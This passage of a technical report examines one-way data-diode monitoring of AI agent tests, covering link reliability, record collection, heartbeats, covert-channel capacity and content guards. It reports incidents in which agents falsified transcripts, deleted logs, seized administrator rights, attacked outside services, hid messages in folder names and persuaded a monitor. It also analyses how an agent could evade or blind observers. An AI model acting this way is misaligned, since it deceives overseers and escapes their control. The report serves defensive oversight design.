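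The fastest reliable setting without those privileges used a separate writing thread, the largest packets and a limit of 500 megabits per second. All 10,000 transfers succeeded and took 2.45 seconds on average. At 750 megabits per second, one series of 10,000 transfers had no failures and another had a single failure, so there is no sharp cutoff between reliable and unreliable speeds.

#### When slower sending made things worse

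Earlier research had recommended sending data more slowly to reduce losses. This usually helped on Linux with a separate writing thread, but with a single thread it lowered the success rate from 99.61% with no rate limit to 75.29% at 750 megabits per second and 32.62% at 500.

Story and den Besten do not establish what causes this effect. Nearly all the failed transfers came with buffer overflows on the receiving computer, so the link was not the cause. The single thread can't fully explain the effect, since some Mac settings showed a smaller version of it with a separate writing thread. Pauses between packets may change when the operating system runs the receiving program, but the experiments did not isolate this.

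This finding complicates monitoring because a feed may be quiet for minutes and then carry a burst of activity. Story and den Besten recommend that the sending program keep its output steady by filling quiet periods with repeated data and padding. The receiver then handles a constant rate, which evaluators can test beforehand.

#### Clustered losses and the choice of program

The lost packets were also close together. In one set of 30,000 fast Linux transfers, 25 failed, each losing one to six packets within a few positions of one another. On the Macs, three failed transfers each lost 13 to 80 consecutive packets.

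Story and den Besten designed their own program, pydiode, around this pattern. It groups data into chunks of 100 packets and by default sends each chunk twice, so the second copy of each packet comes 100 places after the first. It can therefore lose up to 100 packets in a row without losing any data. It ends each transfer with a checksum of all the data. No transfer failed when pydiode sent everything twice, but the margin is not large, since the minimal program had lost 109 packets close together in one earlier trial.

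They also tested three existing programs on Linux. Netcat is a general-purpose network tool with no protection against loss. UDPcast and lidi both offer forward error correction, and lidi comes from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The table gives the Linux results, including the time needed to send 1 gigabit.

| Program | Success with little or no protection | Fastest setting with no failures | Average time |
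|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | None found | None |
| UDPcast | 77% to 83% without error correction | 750 megabits per second, with 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets | 3.98 seconds |
| lidi | 99.29% with its default of 2% repair data | 50% repair data | 1.61 seconds |
| Minimal program | 99.81% to 99.95% with large packets and no rate limit | 500 megabits per second, with a separate writing thread | 2.45 seconds |
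| pydiode | 99.62% when sending once with no rate limit | Sending everything twice, with no rate limit | 2.35 seconds |

Error correction did not guarantee successful transfers. UDPcast still failed occasionally with 16 repair packets per group, and lidi needed far more repair data than its default. The minimal program had no error correction but was reliable because it avoided most packet losses. This supports the paper's advice to reduce packet loss before trying to repair it.

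For a program that will process an agent's output, the amount of code to review matters as well as speed. Lidi was the fastest, but it depends on about 887,000 lines of outside code. Pydiode has 1,887 lines and otherwise needs only Python's standard library, so a security team could realistically read all of Pydiode's own code.

Some failures were also silent. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never exited, and the researchers had to stop it after 60 seconds. UDPcast's receiver once ran for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet. Someone watching a monitoring feed could mistake either problem for an idle sandbox.

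#### What a two-computer test leaves open

The laboratory was simpler than a real test environment. The researchers used one pair of Linux computers and a few Macs, and did not test Windows. They sent fixed-size blocks of random data, whereas a monitoring feed would mix small log records with long transcripts. Nobody tried to attack the link or overload the receiver. The researchers also connected the computers with an ordinary two-way cable to control the experiment, so they tested reliable delivery but not isolation.

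Even 10,000 successful transfers in a row are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. A link running continuously at 500 megabits per second carries 43,200 gigabits a day, so at that failure rate it could have about a dozen failures every day. The 10,000 transfers represent only about seven hours of sending, which is shorter than any of the Anthropic runs that reached real systems.

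In longer trials, which used pydiode to send repeated streams of 1 terabit between Macs, the machines crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. Both sending and receiving machines crashed, and the researchers suspect a fault in Apple's operating system. Story and den Besten could not compare their results with commercial gateways because vendors do not publish reliability figures. An evaluator who needs a feed to run for several days would have to test the complete gateway for at least that long, whichever diode it uses.

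## Watching an agent live through a link that cannot reply

A gateway can deliver only what the sending side collects, even if it loses nothing for days. In layout B, where the model, harness and sandbox all sit behind the diode, evaluators have to choose which records to collect before the run starts, because nobody outside can send in a request for different ones. They also need to know which of those records the agent could falsify.

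### What goes into the feed

The inference server produces the model's reasoning and output, so evaluators can save a copy there before anything reaches the sandbox. The agent can lie in what it writes, but it can't edit the saved copy without breaking into the server. In the OpenAI incident, the agents worked hard to fake their transcripts but left their reasoning candid, and Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. They suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, so a model would have little cause to worry about a scorer reading it. A model trained differently might be less candid.

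The harness records each tool call as the model wrote it, but the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts show that a different command may have run. The agents' preparations to disguise their commands were visible in the transcripts, but once these were complete, an agent could hide what it was doing. The reviewers' AI classifier missed several of the altered transcripts, probably because much of the deception took place in background processes.

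Tool results and any log files in the sandbox are even weaker evidence. Some agents realised that they could edit or delete the logs in their own containers. They correctly concluded that these files were not the real record, but a few tried to edit or delete them anyway in case it helped.

Host events, such as programs starting and files changing, can fill some of these gaps. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a paper on tracking what agents do to files, explains that tracing tools built into an agent's software record only what its components report, so they can miss scripts that the agent writes, compiled programs, and processes that other processes start. A sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can record these. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, to capture system activity and the readable text of the agent's encrypted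 exchanges with its model.

Observers then have to connect each event to something the model did. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a malicious task scheduler entry that starts a program long after the agent has exited, so the event log alone would not link that program to the agent. *AgentLoupe* therefore creates an identifier for each exchange with the model and attaches it to the kernel events that follow.

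A kernel sensor is protected from the agent only while the agent is confined to its sandbox. According to OpenAI, two of its agents separately gained full administrator rights on July 9 over the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. An agent with those rights could interfere with any sensor on the same virtual machine, so at least some sensors need to be outside it, such as on the underlying host or in a separate network switch.

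| Record | Best place to capture it | What an agent that controls its sandbox can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and output | Inference server | The words it writes, but not the saved copy |
| Tool calls | Harness | Which command really runs |
| Tool results and sandbox logs | Sandbox | Everything |
| Host events | Host beneath the sandbox | Its own activity, but not the record, unless it breaks out |
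| Network records | Separate switch or firewall | The traffic it sends, but not the record |
| Screen images | Virtual display, read from the host | What appears on the screen |

If a tool result reports that a command finished quietly while the switch logged thousands of connections, the observers should believe the switch.

### A searchable copy on the outside

Power plants already give outsiders current data without letting them connect to the machines that produce it. Many plants keep a historian, a database of time-stamped readings such as temperatures and pressures. *Unidirectional Security Gateways* (Ginter, 2013) explains how a gateway copies a historian. Software inside the plant queries the historian and sends the results through the diode. Software outside inserts them into a second historian, which everyone outside uses. No query has to cross the diode, and an attack on the copy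 can't reach the plant.

Ginter worked for Waterfall Security, which sells these gateways, but governments now recommend the same arrangement. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in six other countries, covers the computers and networks that run physical processes. It advises operators to copy the historian one way into a buffer network and have office systems query the copy there through an authenticated interface.

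Waterfall Security's *Securing The Digital Nuclear Generation Perimeter* describes the closest match to agent monitoring, a nuclear plant whose gateways copy log servers as well as the historian to the business network. This is a vendor's case study, so its claim of "100% visibility" deserves some caution. Staff can see everything in the copied servers, but those servers may not record everything that happens in the plant.

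An agent test could use the same design. A collector inside the boundary, on a machine the agent can't reach, would receive records from the inference server, the harness, the host sensors and the network equipment. It would stamp each record with its source, the time and a number, and store it. Every second or so, a sending program would read the new records and send them through the diode. On the far side, a receiving program would check the records and insert them into a database. Researchers could search that database and run automated monitors on it as often as they liked without affecting the test.

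Time stamps are easy to add at collection and hard to recover later. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. The reviewers had to estimate those times, and could check their method against exact times for only 20 tool calls.

Observers will want to know the current state of some things, such as which sandboxes are running. Ginter describes a method for industrial devices in which the receiving software stores the latest values and answers queries as if it were the device. This method would also work here. A status page built this way should show the age of each value, because it will keep displaying the last value it received even after the link fails.

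Copying adds a short delay, which matters little for human oversight. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity, and a copy that runs a few seconds behind would use very little of that time.

The copy still contains the agent's words, so it belongs on an isolated network, not on researchers' ordinary computers. US rules similarly require systems that connect classified networks to send their logs through one-way hardware to a secure enclave set up to receive malicious data, according to Owl Cyber Defense, another diode vendor. The logs usually go unfiltered, because a filter could remove or alter evidence that analysts need.

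### Finding out that something is missing

Plant operators trust the machines at the sending end, but election officials can't always do so, which makes their problem closer to that of an agent test. In *Secure Data Export and Auditing Using Data Diodes*, Jones and Bowersox (2006) wanted to publish results from a vote-counting system on the internet without exposing it to attack. They also allowed for the system itself being corrupt.

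Their prototype diode fitted in a mint tin and had fewer than 20 components, so that an election observer with very little knowledge of electronics could check which way it sent data. It used a pair of red lights and ran reliably at 9,600 baud, which is far too slow for a large agent test. The rules they proposed for the data are more useful for such a test.

The sender repeats all the results continuously, so a receiver that misses one will get it on a later round. Each result is a readable line of text followed by a checksum, and the sender pauses briefly after each result so that the receiver can find the start of the next. The officials may declare the system operational only once they can see data arriving on the outside.

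The checksum is simple enough for a novice programmer to follow. It starts at *c₀* = 0. For each character in turn, with *mᵢ* as the character's numerical code, the sender calculates

*cᵢ = (5cᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ) mod 2¹⁶*

where "mod 2¹⁶" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 65,536. The letters O and K have the codes 79 and 75, so "OK" gives 5 × 79 + 75 = 470, while "KO" gives 5 × 75 + 79 = 454. Simply adding the codes would give 154 for both and miss the swap. The checksum reveals accidental damage but not lies, because whoever writes a false record can calculate a correct checksum for it.

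A checksum also can't reveal a record that never arrived. An election system can solve this by repeating the results, which are a short, fixed list. A monitoring feed keeps growing, so its records need sequence numbers. If record 1,043 follows record 1,041, the receiver can detect that 1,042 is missing.

These numbers should keep rising for the whole run. In Story and den Besten's pydiode, packet numbers restart with each chunk, and the chunks alternate between the labels "red" and "blue". If two neighbouring chunks disappeared completely, the colours would still alternate correctly, and only the checksum at the end of the transfer would reveal the loss. That works for a file, but a live feed may run for days, so it would need a checksum of recent records every minute or so.

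The receiver can detect a gap in the sequence numbers only when a later record arrives, so it can miss the loss of the latest records. To fix this, the collector sends a "still alive" message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds with the number of the latest record from each source. If the heartbeat gives 1,043 for the harness and the outside database stops at 1,040, three records are missing.

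A third check is to monitor how much data crosses the diode. GCSB's *Diodes*, a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, recommends this because a sudden change can be a sign of malicious activity. Padding a quiet feed, as Story and den Besten advise, would hide such a change, so observers should count the real records from each source after the receiver removes the filler.

The counts will be harder to interpret than those from an industrial plant. NCSC notes that industrial processes are fairly static and repetitive, which makes unusual activity stand out. *AgentLoupe* points out that an agent given the same request twice may take different actions each time. A threshold strict enough to catch an agent hiding its activity would probably also trigger an alert whenever an agent paused to reason.

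None of these checks can detect a record that the agent suppressed before the collector numbered it. Observers can look for contradictions between sources, such as a connection in the switch's log with no matching program in the host's log. Evaluators can also plant harmless test events in the sandbox at times the agent doesn't know, then confirm that each one reaches the outside database. OpenAI is adding similar automated probes to check that its security controls still work.

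### When the feed goes quiet

Story and den Besten's basic test program treats 200 milliseconds without a packet as the end of a transfer. They first tried 100 milliseconds, but on the Macs this cut off some transfers that were still under way. A person watching a monitoring feed has the same problem over longer periods, because silence may mean that the link has broken, the run has stopped, or the agent is suppressing records.

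Separate heartbeats from the gateway, the harness and each sensor help observers work out why data has stopped arriving. If they all stop together, the link, the gateway or the collector has probably failed, and the agents may still be working unobserved. If the gateway's heartbeat continues but the harness's stops, the run has probably ended or crashed. A run that ends normally should send a closing message with the reason and the number of its last record, so that observers can tell a normal end from a crash. The most worrying pattern is a host sensor that stops reporting while the model is still issuing commands, because the agent may have disabled it.

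Even this is not conclusive. An agent that had taken over the sending machine could keep the heartbeats going and leave out the rest.

During the OpenAI incident, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12. They included all the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The agents came from two batches with different start times. The reviewers spoke with nine of OpenAI's researchers and still do not know why the agents stopped. A remote observer with only a live feed would have had even less information.

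Jones and Bowersox address a similar problem inside a voting machine. They put a diode between the part that collects votes and the part that logs events, so the first part gets no signal showing whether the second is working. They therefore attach a ready light to the logging part and suggest that nobody be allowed to use the machine while the light is off. The equivalent for an agent test would be to stop the run, by another route, whenever the observers have seen no valid heartbeat for a set time.

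The lack of a reply also helps, because the agent can't use the link to find out whether anyone is watching. Jones and Bowersox rejected a related device, the data pump, because it keeps a very slow return channel for acknowledgements. They warned that a corrupt machine could learn from even one bit that "nobody is watching so it is safe to cheat now". Ginter notes that with a true diode, the sender can't even tell whether the receiver is switched on.

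### Text fits on the link, but a thousand screens do not

Outside experts have watched plants through one-way links for years. Owl Cyber Defense's *Gas Turbine Vendor Enables Secure Remote Monitoring of Turbine* describes a gas power plant that disconnected its control network because of a malware attack. The disconnection breached the plant's agreement with the turbine's maker. Data diodes then let the maker receive performance and alarm data again.

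Other products send pictures of the operators' screens. Waterfall Security's *Waterfall for Remote Screen View* (2018) describes a system that lets several experts in different places watch these screens live in a web browser. They advise the plant's staff by telephone, and the staff decide what to change. Owl Cyber Defense's *OV2S* is similar and sends changes to the display as they occur, so a screen that stays still should need little bandwidth.

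OV2S runs its capture software on the computer it monitors. This is reasonable in a plant, but an agent might take control of that software, so evaluators would do better to capture the display from the host. They would mainly need display capture for agents that use a browser or a desktop, since a command-line agent's work is nearly all text.

A made-up example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that 1,000 agents each write 200 bytes of text per second, that tool results raise the total tenfold, and that video of each agent's screen takes 1 megabit per second. The link carries 500 megabits per second, the rate limit in the fastest reliable setting of Story and den Besten's basic program.

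| Illustrative feed | Calculation | Rate | Share of a 500 Mbit/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' text | 1,000 × 200 bytes × 8 bits | 1.6 Mbit/s | 0.3% |
| Text with tool results | 1.6 × 10 | 16 Mbit/s | 3.2% |
| Video of every screen | 1,000 × 1 Mbit/s | 1,000 Mbit/s | 200% |

The text leaves 484 megabits per second of the link's capacity unused. A full day of text and tool results comes to about 173 gigabytes, which the sender could repeat in roughly 48 minutes using only that spare capacity. Repeating records continuously, as the election system does, is therefore practical for text, at least for recent records.

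Video of every screen needs twice the capacity of the link. Evaluators could install more links or send less data. One 100-kilobyte still image per agent every ten seconds, for example, would need 80 megabits per second in total. Waterfall Security's product can also stream screens on demand, but the managers inside the plant control this setting. An outside observer who wanted to see a particular agent's screen would have to ask someone on site to turn on the stream, or wait for that screen's scheduled turn.

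Averages can also hide bursts. If each of the 1,000 agents printed 10 megabytes at once, the link would need 160 seconds to clear the backlog. An agent could deliberately cause such a delay to hold up evidence of something else. The sender should therefore limit each agent's share of the link and send heartbeats and network records first.

Reading the text is harder than sending it. At about four bytes per token, the 16 megabits per second in the example come to 30 million tokens a minute. OpenAI at first limited Wijk and colleagues to 40 million tokens a minute, barely enough to read this feed once, but later raised the limit to 400 million.

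### Questions the observers cannot ask

An observer watching through a data diode cannot request more detail when something looks odd, as they could over an ordinary connection. The system therefore has to be designed to send the detail they are likely to need without a request.

Observers can't request a missing record. Sending records more than once will usually replace any that the link lost, provided that the collector still has them. Staff can also store a complete copy inside the boundary and retrieve it after the run, but that will be too late for anyone deciding whether to end the test.

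Observers also cannot query the live machine. OpenAI's responders recognised the takeover of Artifactory on July 5 by examining the service itself. An observer on the far side of a diode would learn of a similar takeover only if a sensor already reported signs of it. A practical substitute, used by turbine and control-system experts, is to telephone somebody on site, who can run the check and send the result out through the feed. This requires skilled staff on site for as long as the test runs, including at night.

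Third, observers lose the ability to change what the sensors collect. The OpenAI review shows how much this can matter. Wijk and colleagues started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, which led them to substantially revise their account. For example, they had assumed that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Remote observers with a fixed feed could not have asked for the larger set, so evaluators should send more than they expect to need if the link has room.

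## What can still leave through the monitoring feed, and how guards check it

Every extra record in the monitoring feed helps the observers, but it can also let the agent write more data into the feed. A one-way link to a fixed receiver stops the agent from getting replies, opening sessions or choosing where the data goes, but it doesn't limit what the agent writes. The receiver, which the evaluators picked, still gets a stream of bytes that includes some of the agent's own words.

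The monitoring stream gives an agent much less than outbound access, but it can still carry sensitive data out, exploit a flaw in the receiving software, or influence the person or AI model that reads it.

### Three ways a one-way feed can do harm

Which data is sensitive depends on the test. In layout B, the inference server holds the model's weights, and the sandbox may contain passwords or private code that the task needs. A cybersecurity test also produces sensitive data, because when an agent turns a vulnerability into a working attack, the attack appears in the transcript. Evaluators can't remove the attack without removing what the observers need to see, so they have to decide who may read it.

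The receiving software is at risk because several programs interpret the feed, including the receiving proxy, the database and the viewer on a researcher's screen. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, but they could see how it responded. Behind a diode, an agent would get no error messages and couldn't tell whether an attempt had worked. That makes an attack much harder, though an agent may know common log software well enough to guess what would work. If an attack succeeded, malicious code would run on the observers' network. The agent still couldn't receive a reply, but its code could use whatever connections that network had.

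Text in the feed can influence whoever reads it, even if the software has no flaws. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated, and an agent at AISI tried to pressure a software maintainer with invented people. An AI monitor that can browse the web or run commands would be especially risky, because misleading text could lead it to act outside the test environment on the agent's behalf. An AI monitor should be able to raise an alert and do very little else.

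### The confinement problem

Evaluators who run a program they don't trust with data they want to protect face an old problem. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a computing service written by someone else. The service's owner would like to see the data, and the customer wants to make sure that the service can't pass it on. If the service computes wrong answers, the customer has them as evidence, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

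Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can leave data in storage that someone else reads later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill the service sends for its work. Or it can use a covert channel, a path that nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. He doubted that anyone could find every such path in even a moderately complex system.

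One of his rules closely fits the OpenAI incident. If a confined program calls another program that isn't trusted, the second program must be confined too. OpenAI confined its agents but not Artifactory, which had flaws that made it unsafe to trust.

A monitoring feed is more like the bill, because it has to go out and the confined program influences what it contains. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To block it completely, he proposed that the customer determine everything in the bill, which is possible when the customer can calculate the price from published rates. Observers can't do the same for a transcript, because they read it to learn what the agent did, and nobody can work that out beforehand. Evaluators therefore have to settle for something like Lampson's less demanding suggestion for covert channels,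 which was to limit their capacity and accept some leakage.

### How much is too much

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computers (the Orange Book), classes a covert channel's capacity as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as a terminal's normal output. Channels with a maximum below 1 bit per second are acceptable "in most application environments", because closing them could be very expensive. Where possible, the system should be able to record use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

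These numbers were meant for the side effects of a computer shared by people with different clearances. The guideline sets no limit for a monitoring feed, which is an intended channel, but the numbers give a sense of scale. In the earlier example, text and tool results from 1,000 agents ran at 16 megabits per second, 160,000 times the Orange Book's threshold for high capacity.

The table adds two hypothetical secrets, a 256-bit encryption key and a model with 1 terabyte of weights. It assumes that the whole capacity is used to send the secret.

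| Path | Capacity | Data in a day | Time to send the key | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable covert channel | Under 1 bit/s | Under 10.8 kilobytes | Over 4 minutes | Over 250,000 years |
| Threshold for "high" | 100 bits/s | 1.08 megabytes | 2.6 seconds | About 2,500 years |
| One agent's share of the feed | 16 kbit/s | 173 megabytes | Far below a second | About 16 years |
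| The whole feed | 16 Mbit/s | 173 gigabytes | Far below a second | 5.8 days |
| The whole link | 500 Mbit/s | 5.4 terabytes | Far below a second | 4.4 hours |

An agent that can openly write 173 megabytes a day has little need for hidden signals unless someone is checking the visible text and blocking parts of it. A hidden signal also needs a recipient who knows to look for it. Lampson's service had an owner waiting for the data, but an agent under test normally has no accomplice. It could gain one if an intruder got into the observers' database or if other agents read the feed. In the 2026 incidents, agents left notes that agents in other runs found and used. Persuasive text can influence any reader, so evaluators should worry about the visible content first.

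The table also shows that a rate limit can protect large secrets but not small ones. A single agent confined to its own share of the feed would need years to send the weights but could send a key almost at once. Even a channel that the Orange Book accepts could carry a key in minutes. Small secrets therefore shouldn't be in the sandbox, as Anthropic advises for API keys. If a task needs a password, staff can create one for the test and cancel it afterwards.

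An agent that took over the collector or the sending proxy could use the link's full capacity, and it might then be able to reach the weights too. A slower link would give staff days instead of hours to notice, but a link with no spare capacity can't carry repeated records or screen images. Evaluators who only need text should probably accept a fairly slow link and send fewer repeats.

### What a diode leaves unchecked

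Engineers who connect secret networks normally combine one-way hardware with checks on the content. In its January 2026 guidance for industrial plants, NCSC writes that a diode "solely ensures data directionality", while a cross-domain solution adds controls for a particular flow of data across the layers of the network. Hardware enforces some of these controls at key boundaries.

A design does not qualify if untrusted content arrives through a diode and only then does software on the more trusted side try to make it safe. That software may have flaws, so the agency expects hardware to verify at least the structure of the content first. The agency also warns against placing a diode in each direction and letting software on the trusted side manage a two-way exchange, because this would allow requests and replies again even though each diode worked perfectly.

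According to the same guidance, a diode without a full cross-domain solution is well suited to carrying data that is hard to inspect, such as logs and network captures, into an isolated network for security monitoring. The isolated network that holds the outside copy of an agent's transcripts would fit this description. The stricter checks would then apply to whatever leaves that network, such as an alert, a chart or an extract for an auditor.

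Researchers elsewhere could view the monitoring network without copying files from it. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a US Defense Department presentation, describes "access" solutions, the most widely installed kind, which send keystrokes and mouse movements to a less trusted network and return an image of its screen. A researcher could search the transcripts this way, and their own computer would receive only an image of the text. The diode would prevent the keystrokes from passing through the monitoring network to the agent.

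This arrangement has weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) notes that current products depend heavily on software that separates virtual machines, and attackers have broken out of such software before. When both networks appear on one monitor, users can type or paste information into the wrong one. A misleading argument is also just as misleading when shown as a picture instead of text.

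### One record goes through a guard

In an agent test, a guard needs to check the monitoring feed for both secrets and malicious content, because the feed leaves an environment that holds secrets and the untrusted agent writes part of it. In classified networks, filters on outgoing data look mainly for secrets, and filters on incoming data look mainly for malicious content.

Suppose record 1,043 shows that a network switch blocked a program in sandbox 212 from connecting to a public internet address. The designers have given such records a fixed format with seven fields: the source, record number, time, sandbox, destination address, port and result. The guard blocks everything by default, so it doesn't let through a record in any other format.

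The guard then checks the structure. A port must be a whole number from 0 to 65,535, the result must be either "allowed" or "refused", and the time must be close to the guard's own clock. NCSC recommends this "known good" approach, in which designers list what may pass instead of everything that is dangerous. It also tells them to look inside nested content. If a field holds an encoded value, the guard should decode it and check the result, because the encoded value may have the right length and still contain something unexpected.

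Next, the guard writes a new record using only the values it has accepted and discards the original, along with anything extra, such as an unknown field or a stray comment. The Australian Signals Directorate describes software that treats documents the same way. It takes a file apart, removes whatever doesn't fit the rules for that file type, and builds a clean version. It handles embedded files separately. Rebuilding can remove malicious content that no virus scanner has seen before, because the guard doesn't have to recognise it.

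A second filter checks the rebuilt record. It should use different software, and preferably a different operating system, so that one flaw is unlikely to defeat both filters. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* lists related principles, including that filters should be redundant, always run and be impossible to bypass. Encrypted data would pass through unchecked, so the guard has to decrypt whatever it inspects. It therefore handles every transcript in readable form, which makes it a valuable target.

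Before data leaves a secret network, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) also requires a trustworthy source to review it, authorise its release and sign it digitally. The source can be a person or a service, provided the organisation's chief information security officer has verified and authorised it. A program could therefore approve record 1,043 almost instantly, while a longer or more unusual record waited for a human reviewer.

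The guard releases a record that passes every check. Australia's rules for manual transfers require a record that fails to be quarantined until someone decides what to do with it. Staff also log who authorised each transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. They must verify the whole log at least once a month for secret and top secret systems.

#### When blocking a record helps the agent

Quarantine is safe on a classified network, since a blocked message stays secret and the sender can try again, but in an agent test it leaves a gap in what the observers see. An agent that learned what the guard rejects could put such material in its output to hide its actions. Automatic traffic limits have the same weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate wants a guard to act when the size, volume or type of traffic passes a set threshold, and to close the channel if something fails. An agent could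 trigger that threshold by printing a lot of text, and the observers would lose the feed just when they needed it.

The guard should therefore replace each record it blocks with a short notice that lists the record's number, source and size and the reason for blocking it. The notice contains none of the agent's words. Observers can treat a sudden rise in these notices as an alarm, and staff on site can read the quarantined text. If nobody is available to read it, stopping the run is safest.

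#### Where the guard should sit

The guard must also withstand attacks carried in the agent's text. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a "diode sandwich", an intermediate zone between two diodes. In an agent test, both diodes would point outward and the guard would run in the zone. An agent that took over the guard could release any data, but it still couldn't receive a reply from outside. An intruder on the observers' network also couldn't reach the guard to change its rules.

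Staff would have to update the guard from inside the zone, which is inconvenient during a long run. A guard on the observers' side would be easier to manage, but a successful attack on it would let the agent's code run on the network the guard was supposed to protect.

### The record of classified networks

Engineers began building guards in the late 1970s, roughly a decade before firewalls appeared. One early guard let email leave a classified system only after a person had reviewed it. Later mail guards automatically checked addresses, security labels, attachment types and digital signatures. According to Adam, a cross-domain solution opens connections that are normally closed, unlike a firewall, which restricts connections that are normally open.

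The US National Security Agency (NSA) runs a central office for these systems, the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office. It has operated since 2017 and formally replaced an earlier office in February 2019. Its security requirements, called "Raise the Bar", cover every cross-domain solution the US government operates and those developed for foreign military sales. Green Hills Software, a supplier of these systems, dates the first version of the requirements to 2018. The office updates them every year to account for new threats and the flaws it finds.

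The office also runs a testing programme and researches threats to these systems, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. It keeps its standards and guidance on government networks, so outsiders can learn that the requirements exist and roughly what they cover, but not how often approved guards have failed. Decades of use suggest that governments find guards worthwhile, but are much weaker evidence of how a guard would perform against an insider who can write thousands of messages an hour.

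A presidential order shows that even governments have trouble keeping track of their guards. The White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022) calls cross-domain solutions vital systems that need "centralized visibility". It gave NSA's director 60 days to direct agencies that operate them on national security systems to confirm that they were keeping usable logs and had installed the latest authorised patches. The agencies also had to report their progress towards Raise the Bar and any funding shortfalls that held them back. Within 90 days of the memorandum, the relevant agencies had to have an inventory of these systems.

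The government probably ordered a list because it didn't have a complete and current one. The demands for logs and patches also show that guards, like other computers, age and develop known flaws. Adam calls cross-domain solutions high-value targets and warns that agencies can't install one and forget about it. An AI developer that bought a guard would need specialists to maintain it.

*Cross domain approach and architecture*, published by Britain's NCSC in May 2026, describes cross-domain as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in each flow of data, a recent move away from the idea of a single device. The guidance is for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from one. It assumes attackers who can find or obtain attacks on unknown flaws and chain them together. OpenAI's agents found such flaws, so the guidance also applies to evaluators of the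 most capable models, even if they have never handled state secrets.

Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that NCSC now describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. NCSC will gradually replace its older design patterns for importing and exporting data, so an evaluator looking for a design to copy should check that it isn't one of the older patterns.

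### Fixed fields and free text

Guards work best on simple data in a predictable format, such as the fixed-format messages that military systems exchange. Parts of a monitoring feed are like this, but the parts that explain what the agent is thinking are not.

| Record | What a guard can check strictly | What the agent can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats and record counts | Every field, its range and its order | Very little, if the collector creates them |
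| Network records | Addresses, ports, sizes and results | Which connections it attempts, and when |
| Host events | Event type, time and process number | Names of files and programs |
| Tool calls and results | Tool name, length and permitted characters | The text of commands and results |
| Reasoning and output | Length and permitted characters | The text |
| Screen images | Format and dimensions | What the picture shows |

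Names can carry free text into an otherwise strict record. OpenAI's agents left messages in folder names, and a host event that reports a new folder would carry such a message past a guard that checked only the event's structure. The guard could replace each name with a number and keep the list of names inside the boundary. Observers would still see, for example, that sandbox 212 had created 400 folders in a minute, which is enough to raise an alarm, and could ask staff on site to read the names.

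Numbers can also be misleading or carry a signal, because the agent chooses which connections to attempt. The guard can reduce the agent's influence over what crosses by rounding values, grouping events or sending its counts on a fixed schedule. Each step removes detail that an investigator might want, but for network records the loss is usually acceptable, because one successful outside connection is reason enough to stop a sealed test.

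A guard can do much less with the agent's reasoning and output. It can convert the text to plain characters, remove links and active content, and cut off very long lines. These steps protect the receiving software fairly well, but they leave the meaning intact. The guard can still let through a stolen password, which looks like any other string of characters, or a persuasive argument in correctly formatted text.

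Lists of forbidden words help catch accidental leaks, such as a document that still has a secret label on it. They won't stop a deliberate leak, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns against relying on them alone. It also says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide information in valid, complex data, so a cross-domain solution can reduce the capacity for leaks but is unlikely to eliminate them.

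Human reviewers don't close this gap either. The Directorate warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and can become worse as the data gets longer or more frequent. Agent transcripts are long and arrive frequently. A person reading 250 words a minute, at six bytes a word, reads 25 bytes per second. Each agent in the earlier example writes 200 bytes per second, so keeping up with one agent would take eight people reading without a break, or 80 if they also read the tool results. At that rate, 1,000 agents would need 80,000 people.

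When attackers have broken into an industrial plant, NCSC allows the operators to cut its other connections and keep a diode feed running so they can still monitor it. It adds that they may need to check for a while that the incoming data stays within the expected range. Evaluators should treat a test environment as already compromised and apply such checks from the first record. However, an agent's text has no expected range comparable to that of a plant's temperature.

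### Limits, summaries and delays

Evaluators who can't fully check the text can still send less of it, send a summary, or send it later, though observers lose something different in each case.

Limiting each agent's share of the link is the least burdensome guard, but it protects only large secrets such as the model weights. Many agents can each send part of a large file, so evaluators should also limit their combined use of the link.

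Summaries reduce the feed much further. If an AI model inside the boundary writes 500 bytes about each agent every minute, the feed for 1,000 agents is about 67 kilobits per second, 240 times less than the full text and tool results. But the model that writes the summaries takes the agent's words as input, so it may repeat them or be misled by them. Under Biba's low-water mark, a summary is no more trustworthy than the transcript behind it. Summaries also leave out details whose importance nobody has recognised yet. Wijk and colleagues had to revise much of their account of the OpenAI incident after they received more transcripts, and a summary written at the beginning would probably have repeated the original misunderstandings.

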